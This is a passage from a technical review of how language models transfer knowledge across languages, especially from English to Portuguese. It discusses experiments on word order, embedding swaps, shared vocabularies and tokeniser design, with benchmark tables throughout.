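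| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 0.58, 0.59 | 0.16, 0.45 | 0.04, 0.22 | 0.00, 0.05 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 0.88, 0.88 | 0.86, 0.86 | 0.82, 0.82 | 0.34, 0.72 |
| Is the review favourable? (SST-2) | 0.94, 0.94 | 0.92, 0.93 | 0.86, 0.88 | 0.79, 0.83 |
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 0.91, 0.91 | 0.90, 0.91 | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.77, 0.87 |

The words in two questions, without their order, are nearly enough to tell whether the questions match. The score for random order on this task therefore measures the model's knowledge of words and almost none of its knowledge of grammar. Scores on another task, a small set of pronoun puzzles called WNLI, are about 0.56 in almost every condition, including ordinary English, so WNLI shrinks every difference in the averages.

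CoLA is the only one of the nine tasks that tests grammar directly. Its score is a correlation, so guessing scores 0. French word order cut the score from 0.58 to 0.16, and continued pretraining brought it back to 0.45, still well short of 0.59. RoBERTa therefore largely recovers from a change of word order on tasks about meaning, but only partly on the grammar task, even though every word is familiar.

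Wu and colleagues also found this pattern when they fine-tuned the models on sentence inference in three languages other than English. Random order again did much less harm than any change to the embeddings.

### Why the tokeniser conditions leave fragmentation open

The last rows of the first table all have reset embeddings, and their scores in direct fine-tuning are so low that a further loss from splitting could hardly show. All five tokenisers score 0 on CoLA and between 0.34 and 0.54 on MNLI, where guessing among three answers gives 0.33. A Dutch tokeniser that breaks English words into small pieces scored as well as RoBERTa's own in these rows, but this does not prove that splitting is harmless.

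After continued pretraining, scores are far enough above the floor for the result to be meaningful. Splitting words into smaller pieces does little harm when a model has to learn its embeddings from scratch on 15 million tokens. This may be because short pieces such as *un* or *e* occur far more often than whole words, so the model trains on each one more often in the same amount of text. That could offset the harm from splitting while text is scarce.

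An English model that reads Portuguese with its own tokeniser has intact embeddings but receives more pieces per word. Wu and colleagues did not run the matching experiment, which would cut English more finely and keep the embeddings. Zheng and colleagues did run it, using random cuts on generative models, and English scores fell.

Splitting text more finely can also help. When Zheng and colleagues split words into single letters for Llama 3.1 8B, its score on counting letters in words rose from 66.5 to 73.5. When they grouped the digits of ten-digit numbers from the right, as people do with thousands, its score on sums rose from 36.5 to 70.2. Splitting therefore affects scores even when the embeddings are unchanged, and the size and direction of the effect depend on the task. Across the 27 languages in Ghosh and Jyothi's study, the same model lost 27.5 per cent of its score on school mathematics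 and about 20 per cent on reading comprehension.

### New words on English layers

Resetting the embeddings did lasting harm in Oolong partly because the models had so little text to relearn them from. Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019), in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, gave a model far more. Their method has four steps:

1. Pretrain a BERT model on English Wikipedia.
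2. Freeze all its layers and train a new embedding table, with its own vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, on Wikipedia in a second language.
3. Put the English embeddings back, freeze them, and fine-tune the layers on an English task.
4. Swap in the second language's embeddings and test the model in that language.

The model gets no labelled examples in the second language, and the two vocabularies share only a few special symbols. If replacing the embeddings works, layers trained on English can process words of another language once the new embeddings are compatible with them.

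The comparison model has the same design and the same two vocabularies, but it learned both languages together from the start. The scores are averages over all the languages in each test, which include English but not Portuguese.

| Test | Embeddings swapped | Both languages from the start | Swapped model, English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news documents by topic (MLDoc) | 81.2 | 80.8 | 93.5 |
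| Recognising paraphrases (PAWS-X) | 86.0 | 87.5 | 93.6 |
| Sentence inference (XNLI) | 67.8 | 71.1 | 83.1 |
| Finding the answer to a question in a passage (XQuAD) | 61.1 | 67.0 | 83.9 |

The gap between the two models widens from the top of the table to the bottom. Topic classification needs only a few keywords, as Artetxe and colleagues point out, and the swap does not lower the score. Finding an answer requires marking exactly where it begins and ends, which depends on sentence structure, and the swap lowers the score by almost six points.

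Artetxe and colleagues tried three additions. Relearning the values that BERT attaches to each position, which should help with a different word order, raised the inference average to 69.1, but question answering failed for Turkish and Hindi, with scores of 16.2 and 19.3. Adding random noise to the embeddings during fine-tuning, so that the layers rely less on their exact values, brought the inference average to 70.0. With noise, Spanish, the closest of the languages to Portuguese, scored 75.2 on inference, against 81.7 for English. Adding small trainable layers, called adapters, between the frozen ones raised question answering to 66.8, almost level with the model that learned both languages together. New embeddings were therefore nearly enough for inference, but question answering also needed some change to the model's processing.

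To see what kind of knowledge transfers, Artetxe and colleagues ran the method in reverse, from other languages into English, where tests of grammar exist. One test asks which of two sentences has the verb agreeing with its subject, so guessing gives 50 per cent. A model pretrained on English scored 86.5, and one transferred from Bulgarian scored 58.4. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the Bulgarian model scored 56.9, close to the English model's 59.1. Artetxe and colleagues conclude that grammar transfers less well than meaning. The grammar result is clear, but the meaning result is weak because the English model itself was not far above guessing.

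#### The same swap in a generative model

de Vries and Nissim (2020), in *As Good as New*, did the swap with English GPT-2, moving it to Italian and Dutch. A generative model has to write the new language, so its mistakes are visible. They froze the layers of the smallest GPT-2 and trained new embeddings on about 13 gigabytes of text in each language. The perplexity, roughly the number of tokens the model is in effect choosing between at each step, came to 44.2 for Italian and 48.9 for Dutch. The next larger GPT-2 did worse, at 81.2 and 185.0, perhaps because they stopped its training too early.

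The nearest neighbours of most English tokens in the new embedding tables were translations. For example, *clothes* lay next to *vestiti* in Italian and *kleren* in Dutch. In a sample of 200 tokens, 85 per cent of the Italian matches and 89 per cent of the Dutch ones were correct. The frozen English layers had pulled the new words into roughly the same positions as the English words.

The model got some Italian grammar right where it differs from English. It put adjectives after their nouns and wrote the article that Italian needs before a possessive, as in *il suo nome* ("his name", literally "the his name"). The layers had not changed, so these patterns must have come from the embeddings. But the model sometimes ignored gender agreement and used the masculine singular, and it wrote *di la* for *della* ("of the"). In Dutch it sometimes kept English word order in subordinate clauses, where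 the verb belongs at the end. Portuguese shares the Italian difficulties, since it has gender agreement and contracts *de* + *a* to *da*.

The correct adjectives make it harder to separate word order from word identity, because a word's embedding also carries information about how the word behaves in a sentence. A model that loses its embeddings therefore loses some grammar too, and it can pick up some of the new language's grammar when it learns new embeddings.

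#### What exactly is carried over

In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Monolingual Models*, Gogoulou, Ekgren and colleagues (2021) retrained models from other languages on English, and every one scored higher on GLUE than an English model trained from scratch. Higher scores alone do not prove that grammatical knowledge transferred, so they also examined the models' internal values. They attribute the advantage partly to syntactic and semantic knowledge from the first language.

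*Transfer of Structural Knowledge from Synthetic Languages* (2025) examines models pretrained on artificial languages, whose tokens open and close structures much as brackets do, and then moved to English. Some of these languages prepared the models better than others, but the models did not sort English tokens into openers and closers. The paper's explanation is that a network can adapt computations learned for one task to another in arbitrary ways, without carrying over the original structure. An English model's advantage in Portuguese could likewise come partly from layers that are good at combining information in general. A test of a specific pattern, such as verb agreement, is therefore better evidence that the pattern has transferred than a higher average on GLUE.

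### Tests where word order counts for more

In Oolong, the models always had training examples in the altered word order. *When is BERT Multilingual?* (Deshpande, Talukdar and Narasimhan, 2021) mostly studies models pretrained on two languages at once, but its baseline is an encoder pretrained and fine-tuned only on ordinary text in one language, then tested on altered text. The table gives the baseline's scores, averaged over English, French, Hindi and Arabic versions. The figures in brackets are for a model that was also pretrained on the altered text and was given labelled examples in it.

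| Task | Reversed | Random order | Order borrowed from another language | Every token replaced by a new one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference | 55.6 (68.6) | 57.6 (66.2) | 67.6 (68.7) | 33.6 (70.3) |
| Finding names | 40.3 (87.0) | 38.2 (73.6) | 60.9 (77.5) | 3.0 (85.6) |
| Labelling parts of speech | 58.2 (94.4) | 59.6 (84.8) | 86.2 (93.8) | 0.8 (95.8) |
| Answering questions | 24.6 (55.6) | not tested | not tested | 5.3 (61.2) |

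Replacing every token, which is close to resetting the embeddings, does the most harm in every task, so the ranking agrees with Oolong. The size of the word-order effect differs, however. Even the mild change lowers scores by more than 16 points for finding names, but by about one point for inference. Labelling each word depends on its neighbours far more than judging a whole sentence does, and GLUE contains no word-labelling tasks.

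Part of the damage from reversal and random order may come from broken words, because Deshpande and colleagues reordered tokens, not words. A word split into three tokens can end up with them in the wrong order or scattered across the sentence. The mild change rearranges whole phrases, so it is probably the better guide to a real language such as Portuguese.

Predicting a missing word is even more sensitive to word order. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) tested two multilingual encoders, multilingual BERT and XLM-R, which restored 44 and 33 per cent of the missing words in normal text. When the sentences were fully scrambled, accuracy fell close to zero in every language, including Spanish and Russian, even though Russian marks the roles of nouns with case endings. Replacing words with their dictionary forms made almost no difference.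 Random order left most of the score intact in Oolong because a model can get a rough idea of a review's tone from the words alone. To recover the exact word in a gap, it needs the surrounding words in their places.

#### Learning a new order from nothing

Among generative models, the most controlled test of word order includes Portuguese. Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on reordered speeches from the European Parliament in ten languages. Each model read 650,000 sentences and had a vocabulary of 16,000 tokens learned from its own language. The chance of each possible reordering π of a sentence follows a formula with a single dial, θ:

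P(π) = e^(−θ·d) / Z

Here d is the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring words needed to restore the original order, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Robot the paints cat the* is two swaps away from *the robot paints the cat*, so at θ = 1 it is e^(−2), or about 0.14, times as likely as the original. At θ = 0 all orders are equally likely, and at strongly negative values the sentence is reversed. Mayer Martins and colleagues drew one reordering for each sentence length and applied it to every sentence of that length, so even the most scrambled order follows a fixed rule that a model could learn.

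Surprisal is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It rose in all ten languages as the order became less regular, and was highest around θ = 0. Reversal had little effect. The difference between a reordering and its mirror image was about 6 per cent of the effect of fully irregular order. In Oolong, reversal reduced performance more than French order did, even after continued pretraining. This is probably because RoBERTa had already learned normal English order and had to unlearn it, while the new models started with no learned order.

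Mayer Martins and colleagues also compared shuffling whole words with shuffling tokens. Shuffling tokens raised surprisal more, especially in the Baltic, Slavic and Uralic languages, whose words tend to be split into more tokens. Experiments that shuffle tokens therefore overstate the importance of word order, and they overstate it most in languages whose words are split into the most tokens.

### Nonsense words in English grammar

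In contrast to Oolong's word-order tests, Lupyan and Yang (2026), in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, kept English word order, endings and function words such as *the* and *of*, but replaced the content words with invented ones, so that *federal law* became *sprarb phlaint*. They asked large generative models to translate the altered text into ordinary English. In one passage on law in the United States, Google's Gemini recovered that federal law overrides conflicting state law, but it guessed that a regulation on medical device labels was about cigarettes. The structure had preserved how the things in the text were related, but not what they were.

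OpenAI's GPT-5.1 translated 150 passages of fiction, screenplays and speech, with an average similarity to the originals of 0.59. The score was 0.43 when each translation was compared with a random passage of the same kind. Famous books scored highest, at up to 0.99, presumably because the model recognised them, but it also recovered some unpublished student essays well. Passages with a larger share of function words were easier to recover.

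Only models trained to reason at length before answering succeeded at the task. Models tuned to follow instructions did it badly, and models that had only been pretrained could not do it at all. The test is also easier than reading Portuguese, which replaces the function words and endings as well.

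## What a shared vocabulary does in multilingual models

In Oolong, English models did worst when they lost their embeddings and had to learn new ones. A multilingual model doesn't have this problem because it learns embeddings for all its languages during pretraining. The languages share one vocabulary, so a token that occurs in both English and Portuguese has a single embedding, which training adjusts whenever the token appears in either language. Researchers have long suspected that this sharing lets a model apply in Portuguese what it learned in English. Experiments since 2019 have tested the idea, with conflicting results.

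### Dividing one vocabulary among many languages

The makers of a multilingual vocabulary usually run BPE or the unigram method on a mixture of text in all the languages. A sequence of letters gets an entry if it is frequent enough in the mixture, so a language with more text in the sample gets more entries. Related languages use many of the same entries.

Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, counted the shared entries in the vocabulary of XLM-R, which has about 250,000 tokens. Their English text used 78,469 different tokens and their Spanish text 78,381, and 73,455 of these were the same. The usual measure of overlap divides the shared tokens by all the tokens that occur in either language:

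overlap = 73,455 ÷ (78,469 + 78,381 − 73,455) = 0.88

English and Chinese have different scripts, but their overlap is still 0.68. A token counts as shared even if it occurs only once in one of the languages, and web text in any language contains foreign names and quotations. A better measure is the proportion of running text made up of shared tokens, which is 99 per cent for Spanish, 71 per cent for Chinese and 61 per cent for Arabic.

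When a vocabulary of fixed size covers more languages, each language gets fewer entries. *To Each Language Its Tokenizer* (Signe, Pilchen and colleagues, 2026) compares large multilingual vocabularies with 24,000-token vocabularies that were each learned from a single language. French text took 24 per cent more tokens with Llama 3's vocabulary than with the small French one, and 9 per cent more with Gemma 3's, which is twice the size of Llama 3's. English text took 2 per cent fewer tokens with either large vocabulary than with the small English one. A bigger vocabulary also uses more parameters. The 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 uses 22 per cent of its parameters for its 256,000 tokens.

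A tokeniser with a shared vocabulary can also split a word badly even when the vocabulary contains the right pieces. *LangMAP* (Meister, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the German *Rathaus* ("town hall"), which should split into *Rat* and *haus*. A BPE tokeniser trained mostly on English merges *t* and *h* early, so it can no longer produce *Rat*. The LangMAP method keeps the vocabulary but gives each token a separate probability in each language, then picks the most probable split. In all four Latin-script languages tested, more of the splits fell at the boundaries between stems and endings. The group also fine-tuned two small models with the new splits and tested their grammar, but only one of nine comparisons with the original tokeniser showed a clear difference.

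### Anchors and false friends

Identical strings in two languages are called anchor points. Names and numerals are the simplest examples, and Portuguese and English also share words such as *hospital*, *animal* and *me* (*ela me viu* is "she saw me"). If *hospital* has the same embedding in both languages, English sentences about doctors and Portuguese sentences about *médicos* both shape it. This could make the embeddings of surrounding words, such as *doctor* and *médico*, more similar, and so bring the two languages closer together.

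Other shared strings are false friends. In Portuguese, *as* is "the" before a feminine plural noun, *data* is "date" and *come* is "eats". *No time* is correct in both languages, but in Brazil it means "on the team". The same embeddings of *no* and *time* are used for both meanings, so the model's layers have to use context to distinguish them.

### Early tests with encoders

Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (*How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, 2019) studied the BERT that Google pretrained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. They fine-tuned it to find names in one language and tested it in another, for every pair among 16 languages, including Portuguese, and measured how much the subword pieces in names overlapped between the two languages. The English BERT's scores fell as the overlap fell, and were near zero when the two languages had different scripts. Multilingual BERT's scores hardly depended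 on overlap, and were between 40 and 70 even for pairs with almost none.

The main obstacle for the English BERT was the lack of a link between English and Spanish, rather than its English vocabulary. The model could handle Spanish split into English pieces as long as it had Spanish examples to learn from. When Pires and colleagues both trained and tested it on Spanish names, it scored 81.8, not far below the 85.7 of an earlier specialised system.

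Word order affected how well multilingual BERT transferred between languages, though the difference most relevant to Portuguese had little effect. On labelling parts of speech, average accuracy was 73.3 per cent for transfer between languages that put adjectives before nouns, as English does, and 70.9 per cent for transfer from these languages to ones that put adjectives after nouns, as Portuguese does. Verb position had a much larger effect. Transfer between languages with the verb in the middle of the sentence gave 81.6 per cent, while transfer from these languages to ones with the verb at the end gave 66.5 per cent.

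Even so, Pires and colleagues suspected that shared tokens caused transfer. They proposed that tokens found in every language, such as numbers and web addresses, pull their neighbours into a common space, and that the effect then spreads to other words. They could not test this with multilingual BERT because all its languages share such tokens. *Beto, Bentz, Becas* (2019) also reported a strong correlation between vocabulary overlap and transfer, but languages that share many pieces tend to be related, so their grammar is usually similar too.

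*Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (K, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested the effect of overlap directly by removing it. The researchers mapped every character in the English Wikipedia to a different Unicode character, creating a language they called Fake-English. It has the grammar and word frequencies of English but shares no characters with any other text. They pretrained encoders on two languages at a time, fine-tuned them on sentence inference in English or Fake-English, and tested them in the other language in the pair.

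| Test language | With English | With Fake-English |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.3 | 70.9 |
| Russian | 66.4 | 65.7 |
| Hindi | 60.1 | 59.6 |

Removing all the vocabulary overlap between languages lowered inference scores by at most 1.4 points. On finding names, the scores for Spanish and Hindi rose slightly and the score for Russian fell by about three points. Scrambling the word order during pretraining lowered scores much more. With the heaviest scrambling, the Spanish score fell from 70.9 to 62.5 for inference and from 62.6 to 39.4 for finding names.

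Conneau and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2019). They gave each language its own BPE merges and put a language label in front of every entry, so that *Paris* became a different token in each language. They also created extra anchors (shared tokens) by mixing in dictionary translations. Anchors had a clear effect, especially between distantly related languages, but transfer still worked without any. Transfer depended far more on the two languages sharing layers. *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?* (2022) covers the same experiment and concludes that earlier work had overestimated the role of anchors.

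Deshpande and colleagues found much the same with a made-up copy of each language in which every token was new. An encoder pretrained on both the original and the copy did about as well in the copy without labelled examples as with them. But a copy is the easiest possible case for transfer because its grammar is identical to the original's.

### Generative models without shared tokens

Kallini and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion for generative models. They trained 24 models the size of the smallest GPT-2, each on English and one other language. They tokenised all the text with the XLM-R tokeniser and varied only which tokens shared an ID across the two languages. Unlike the earlier experiments, this kept the segmentation and the length of the tokenised text constant.

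Each language pair had four versions: all shared tokens kept, only those with the most similar meanings, only those with the least similar meanings, or none. The researchers ranked tokens by comparing the internal values XLM-R gives them in English sentences with those it gives them in the other language. Tokens with similar meanings include names and cognates such as *actor*, while those with different meanings include false friends such as *pie*, which is "foot" in Spanish. After fine-tuning on English inference, the models scored as follows in the second language (guessing gives 33 per cent).

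| Second language | All shared | Similar meanings only | Different meanings only | None shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 42.7 |
| German | 69.4 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 35.0 |
| Chinese | 63.3 | 60.4 | 55.9 | 36.4 |
| Arabic | 61.3 | 61.1 | 49.4 | 32.9 |
| Turkish | 49.5 | 56.1 | 52.3 | 37.8 |
| Swahili | 48.2 | 49.3 | 43.5 | 33.8 |

Without shared tokens, transfer almost disappeared. The Spanish score on question answering fell from 52.8 to 7.5. The English scores hardly changed, so the models had learned the task but could not apply it in the other language.

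In Spanish and German, sharing only the tokens with different meanings worked about as well on inference as sharing all tokens. Tokens with different meanings make up 67 per cent of the Spanish text, and those with similar meanings make up 19 per cent. In Arabic, the tokens with similar meanings matter more, and Kallini and colleagues note that they are often English words in Arabic text. Portuguese is much closer to Spanish than to any other language in the table, so false friends like *no* and *time* would probably do little harm.

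Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026), in *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, offer a likely reason. They trained small generative models on Dutch and English, and gave words with the same spelling either one embedding for both languages or a separate one for each. Words with the same meaning in both, such as *winter*, were easier to predict than comparable words from one language, but only when they had a shared embedding. The same was true of false friends such as *brand*, which is "fire" in Dutch. Most of the advantage came from frequency, since a shared embedding gets training from both languages. By this account, a model of Portuguese and English learns *time* sooner because the word appears in both. The tests used only 54 sentence pairs and measured how predictable a word was, not whether the model understood it correctly.

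#### Why the two sets of experiments disagree

K and colleagues' model scored 70.9 in Spanish without any shared tokens, while Kallini and colleagues' model scored 42.7. Script and test can't explain the gap, because both models were tested in Spanish on the same inference benchmark. The type of model might explain it, since K, Conneau, Deshpande and their colleagues all trained encoders.

Generative models can learn a second language through entirely new tokens. De Vries and Nissim taught an English GPT-2 to write Italian this way, but they froze the English layers, so the new embeddings had to fit them. When a generative model learns two languages at once with no tokens in common, nothing forces it to process them in the same way. The same is true of an encoder, so this does not explain why encoders did so anyway. The encoder and generative experiments also used different texts and training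 schedules, so the obvious next experiment would be to train both types of model on the same text.

Kallini and colleagues also found that similar embeddings do not guarantee transfer. In the models with no shared tokens, words with similar meanings were still somewhat closer together across languages than words with different meanings, yet the models could barely transfer. In the Turkish model that shared only tokens with different meanings, this pattern was reversed, but the model still scored 52.3, more than the one that shared everything.

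### Rewriting eight languages in one alphabet

If shared tokens drive transfer, creating more of them should improve it. In *One Form to Transfer Them All*, Zhang, Jencks and colleagues (2026) tried to create more by respelling text. They trained generative models on English, Spanish, Russian, Polish, Hindi, Urdu, Tamil and Malayalam in three versions: normal spelling, phonetic symbols, and plain Latin letters without accents. Each version had its own vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The scores below are for the largest models (1.03 billion parameters) after fine-tuning on sentence inference.

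| Language | Normal spelling | Phonetic symbols | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight | 79.7 | 81.2 | 81.6 |
| Spanish | 81.4 | 83.7 | 84.1 |
| French (not in pretraining) | 72.3 | 69.1 | 78.3 |
| Bengali (not in pretraining) | 66.2 | 71.5 | 75.6 |

Latin letters gave the best results overall, but the gains did not follow the number of shared tokens. Phonetic symbols left English and Spanish with fewer tokens in common, yet the Spanish score rose by more than two points. French gained six points from Latin letters although it already uses the Latin alphabet, as Portuguese does.

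Less fragmentation is an explanation that fits these results better. With normal spelling, the vocabulary has to hold pieces in six scripts, which leaves fewer entries for each. The same training text came to 50 billion tokens in normal spelling and 33 billion in either of the other two versions. Using one alphabet for all eight languages therefore reduces fragmentation as well as increasing sharing, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

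Zhang and colleagues report that the advantage of Latin letters grows with model size. For inference in languages outside pretraining, it rose from 1.6 points in the smallest model to 6.3 in the largest, but in the eight pretraining languages it shrank from 3.3 to 1.9 points. Respelling text also did not help a model already trained on normal spelling. When the group fine-tuned the largest such model on text in Latin letters, its average fell from 79.7 to 70.4. In Portuguese, dropping the accents would also merge words such as *avó* and *avô*.

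### Which languages should get the entries

Dividing the vocabulary more evenly can backfire. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) trained 123 generative models with 54 different tokenisers. In the main comparison, the models had 1.27 billion parameters and learned from the same mixture of 31 languages, mathematics and code. The researchers measured performance on each language in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode one byte of text using the model's predictions. Lower is better, and scores are comparable between tokenisers because the bytes are the same.

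Of the 25 single changes tested, learning the vocabulary only from English was the worst. It raised average bits per byte over the 31 languages by 0.039. Leaving a language out of the tokeniser's training sample made predictions in that language worse for all 31, most of all for Chinese (by 0.264) and Korean (0.088). Widening the sample from six languages to 31 helped 30 of them and made no measurable difference to English.

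Giving more vocabulary entries to the languages with the least training text made the models worse at predicting text in those languages. In one test, Meister and colleagues reversed the languages' proportions in the tokeniser's sample, which gave the largest share to Tamil, one of the two smallest languages in the mixture. Tamil's bits per byte rose by 0.267, more than any other language's. The rise was about half as large, 0.14, in a run that never repeated any text. The researchers suspect that the models had too little Tamil text to learn embeddings for so many new tokens, and they recommend sampling text for the tokeniser in proportion to the amount available.

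The effect of the tokeniser also depends on the language. Results varied more between tokenisers for languages with less training text (a rank correlation of −0.52), and 16 of the 54 tokenisers were the best choice for at least one language. An average over many languages can therefore hide a vocabulary's poor results in one of them.

### Better alignment, the same transfer

The models of von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu, described in the section on rebuilding words, matched sentences to their translations in earlier layers when fewer languages shared the vocabulary and the vocabulary split words less. Harrasse and colleagues found that middle layers mostly use features common to several languages. One would expect a model whose layers treat two languages alike to also learn more about one from the other.

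Von Rad and colleagues tested this by comparing a bilingual model with a model trained on one language alone, after both had read the same number of tokens in that language:

transfer = (L₁ − L₂) ÷ L₁ × 100

Here L₁ is the monolingual model's loss in bits per byte, and L₂ is the bilingual model's. A positive result means the second language helped. The table gives averages over German, French, Arabic and Chinese, each paired with English.

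| Languages the vocabulary covers | Transfer from English | Transfer into English |
|---|---|---|
| 419 | −0.19 | −2.76 |
| 20 | −0.69 | −3.08 |
| 5 | −0.68 | −2.43 |
| 2 | −0.65 | −2.29 |

Less splitting did not increase transfer in either direction, and the language pair mattered more. Adding English helped French, made little difference to German, and slightly hurt Arabic and Chinese. Adding any of the four languages made performance in English worse, presumably because a model of fixed size had to learn two languages.

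Better vocabularies did improve performance on tasks, however. Replacing the 419-language vocabulary with the five-language one raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks by 5.2 points in German and 2.3 points in English. The five-language vocabulary also fitted 20 to 48 per cent more text into the same number of tokens, but this explains only part of the gain in prediction. Most of that gain remained when von Rad and colleagues compared models trained on equal amounts of text. The extra benefit of training on a second language did not increase.

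In French and Arabic, models with the two-language vocabulary also shared more of the units they used to recall facts with English. Von Rad and colleagues found the 100 units in the feed-forward blocks that contributed most to a fact in English, switched them off, and measured how much this impaired recall of the same fact in the other language. They divided this by the harm from switching off the units that mattered most in the other language itself. For French, the ratio was 0.34 with the vocabulary for 419 languages and 0.56 with the one for two. For Arabic, it rose from 0.10 to 0.33. Chinese showed little change. The French model with the two-language vocabulary used many of the same units to recall a fact in either language, but it gained no more from English text than the one with the 419-language vocabulary.

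This result is compatible with that of Kallini and colleagues, who removed the sharing of tokens between languages but left the way text was split unchanged. Von Rad and colleagues used a shared vocabulary in all their models and varied how finely it split text in each language. The measures also differed, since Kallini and colleagues tested transfer with a task learned in English, while von Rad and colleagues measured gains in predicting text. Some shared tokens may be essential for transfer in small generative models, while further refinements to the vocabulary may add little.

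The findings of von Rad and colleagues also fit those of Meister and colleagues. Both studies found that a model predicts worse when its vocabulary is spread over languages it never learns. Von Rad and colleagues' bilingual models read up to 15 billion tokens in each language, which was plenty of text to learn embeddings for the extra entries, whereas Tamil had too little. All the models in both studies had fewer than 1.3 billion parameters, so neither study shows what happens at the size of today's leading models. Von Rad and colleagues also trained each version only once.

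### A separate vocabulary for each language

Signe and colleagues instead gave each of 21 European languages, including Portuguese, its own list of 24,000 tokens that the model can read and write in that language. The lists total 504,000 entries, but many tokens appear in more than one list, so the merged vocabulary has only 376,375. A token such as *hospital* can still have one embedding for English and Portuguese, so the languages are less separated than in the experiments with no shared tokens.

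The generative models had 2.5 billion parameters, not counting the embeddings, and trained on text that was 70 per cent English. One model used a single vocabulary of 384,000 tokens throughout. Another used only the token list for the language of each batch. A third did the same half the time and added the lists of two other languages the rest of the time. The table shows scores for summarising in Portuguese and translating from English into French.

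| Training | Portuguese summaries, Portuguese list | Portuguese summaries, all lists | Translation into French |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vocabulary | – | 17.9 | 32.4 |
| Own list only | 19.4 | 5.1 | 15.0 |
| Own list, sometimes with two others | 18.5 | 17.5 | 32.2 |

With its own list, the second model wrote Portuguese summaries at least as well as the single-vocabulary model, and it matched that model on multiple-choice questions in all the languages reported. But it failed when it had to handle several lists at once, mixing tokens from different languages in its Portuguese summaries because it had never had to choose between them during training. When Signe and colleagues let it read with all the lists but write only with the Portuguese one, the score recovered to 18.5.

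Translation is harder to fix, since the model has to read one language and write another. Limiting its output to French tokens raised the score from 15.0 to 26.0, still well short of 32.4. The model often answered in English even in Bulgarian, which is easy to tell apart from English by its script. Adding other languages' lists during training fixed most of this. One extra list raised the French score to 27.4, and two raised it to about 32.

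A model trained in this way can drop the lists it does not need. At 2.5 billion parameters, keeping one list of 24,000 tokens instead of a conventional vocabulary of 256,000 removes 21 to 35 per cent of the parameters, depending on whether the model uses the same embedding table for input and output. At 30 billion parameters, the reduction is at most 10 per cent.

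## English, Portuguese and multilingual models on Portuguese tasks

Someone with a Portuguese task and some labelled examples can fine-tune a model pretrained on English, on Portuguese or on many languages. De Souza and colleagues made the most direct comparison of English and Portuguese pretraining. Their four single-language BERT models each had 12 layers and were trained from random weights on 12 to 20 gigabytes of text.

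### How much of English pretraining survives

The two Portuguese tasks are FaQuAD and ASSIN 2. In FaQuAD the model finds the answer to a question in a passage, and F1 measures how much the words it picks overlap with the correct ones. ASSIN 2 has only two possible answers, so guessing gives about 50 per cent. In the table, "None" is the model trained only on the labelled examples.

| Pretraining | FaQuAD (F1) | Share of gain kept | ASSIN 2 (accuracy) | Share of gain kept |
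|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.23 | – | 70.22 | – |
| Vietnamese | 40.00 | 40% | 80.64 | 64% |
| German | 43.85 | 52% | 77.45 | 44% |
| English | 45.22 | 56% | 82.56 | 76% |
| Portuguese | 59.28 | 100% | 86.56 | 100% |

The shares come from a simple formula:

share = (foreign model − no pretraining) ÷ (Portuguese model − no pretraining)

On FaQuAD, the English model achieves 56 per cent of the gain from Portuguese pretraining, (45.22 − 27.23) ÷ (59.28 − 27.23). The shares for ASSIN 2 are less reliable because Portuguese pretraining adds only 16 points there, so a one-point change in the English model's score moves its share by six percentage points. The untrained model already gets 70 per cent on ASSIN 2, probably because superficial cues are enough to classify some pairs.

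In the other direction, the Portuguese model kept 87 per cent of the gain on English question answering and 63 per cent on English inference. The difference in question answering may have more to do with the number of labelled examples than with the languages. FaQuAD has 837 training examples and its English counterpart, SQuAD, has about 88,000. The share of the gain that the Portuguese model kept rises with the number of examples, from 56 per cent on German (11,518 examples) to 64 per cent on Vietnamese (18,579) and 87 per cent on English. If the number of examples is the reason, the models learned a good deal of the new language during fine-tuning, and 837 examples were too few for that. Inference doesn't follow this pattern, since the English training set is far larger than the Portuguese one but the share is smaller.

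The experiment also changed the language and the vocabulary together, so the 44 per cent shortfall on FaQuAD could come from how words were split, the embeddings or the grammar. De Souza and colleagues give only one score for each combination, so it isn't clear how much the figures would vary from run to run.

### Portuguese in "English" training text

An English model's training data may also include some Portuguese. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, ran a language-identification program over the training text of several English models. They counted each line that the program labelled as another language with a confidence above 0.6, and checked 200 of these lines per corpus by hand. Most of the checked lines were in other languages, but more than a quarter of those from a collection of stories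 were in English, many of them snippets of dialogue. The counts are therefore estimates.

They then tested the models on Portuguese and many other languages. The table gives the Portuguese results for the smaller version of each model.

| Model | Portuguese tokens in pretraining | Tokens per Portuguese word | Bits per character for hidden words | Parts of speech, layers frozen | Parts of speech, fine-tuned |
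|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (English) | 44,000 | 1.86 | 3.44 | 85.6 | 95.4 |
| RoBERTa (English) | 11.5 million | 1.76 | 1.66 | 91.6 | 96.6 |
| Multilingual BERT | not counted | 1.45 | 1.13 | 94.1 | 97.5 |
| XLM-R (multilingual) | not counted | 1.43 | 1.32 | 97.0 | 97.6 |

Bits per character measures how badly a model predicts hidden words, so lower is better. In the frozen test, Blevins and Zettlemoyer trained only a simple classifier on top of the model. Giving every word its most common label scores 83.5, so the English BERT's layers add very little.

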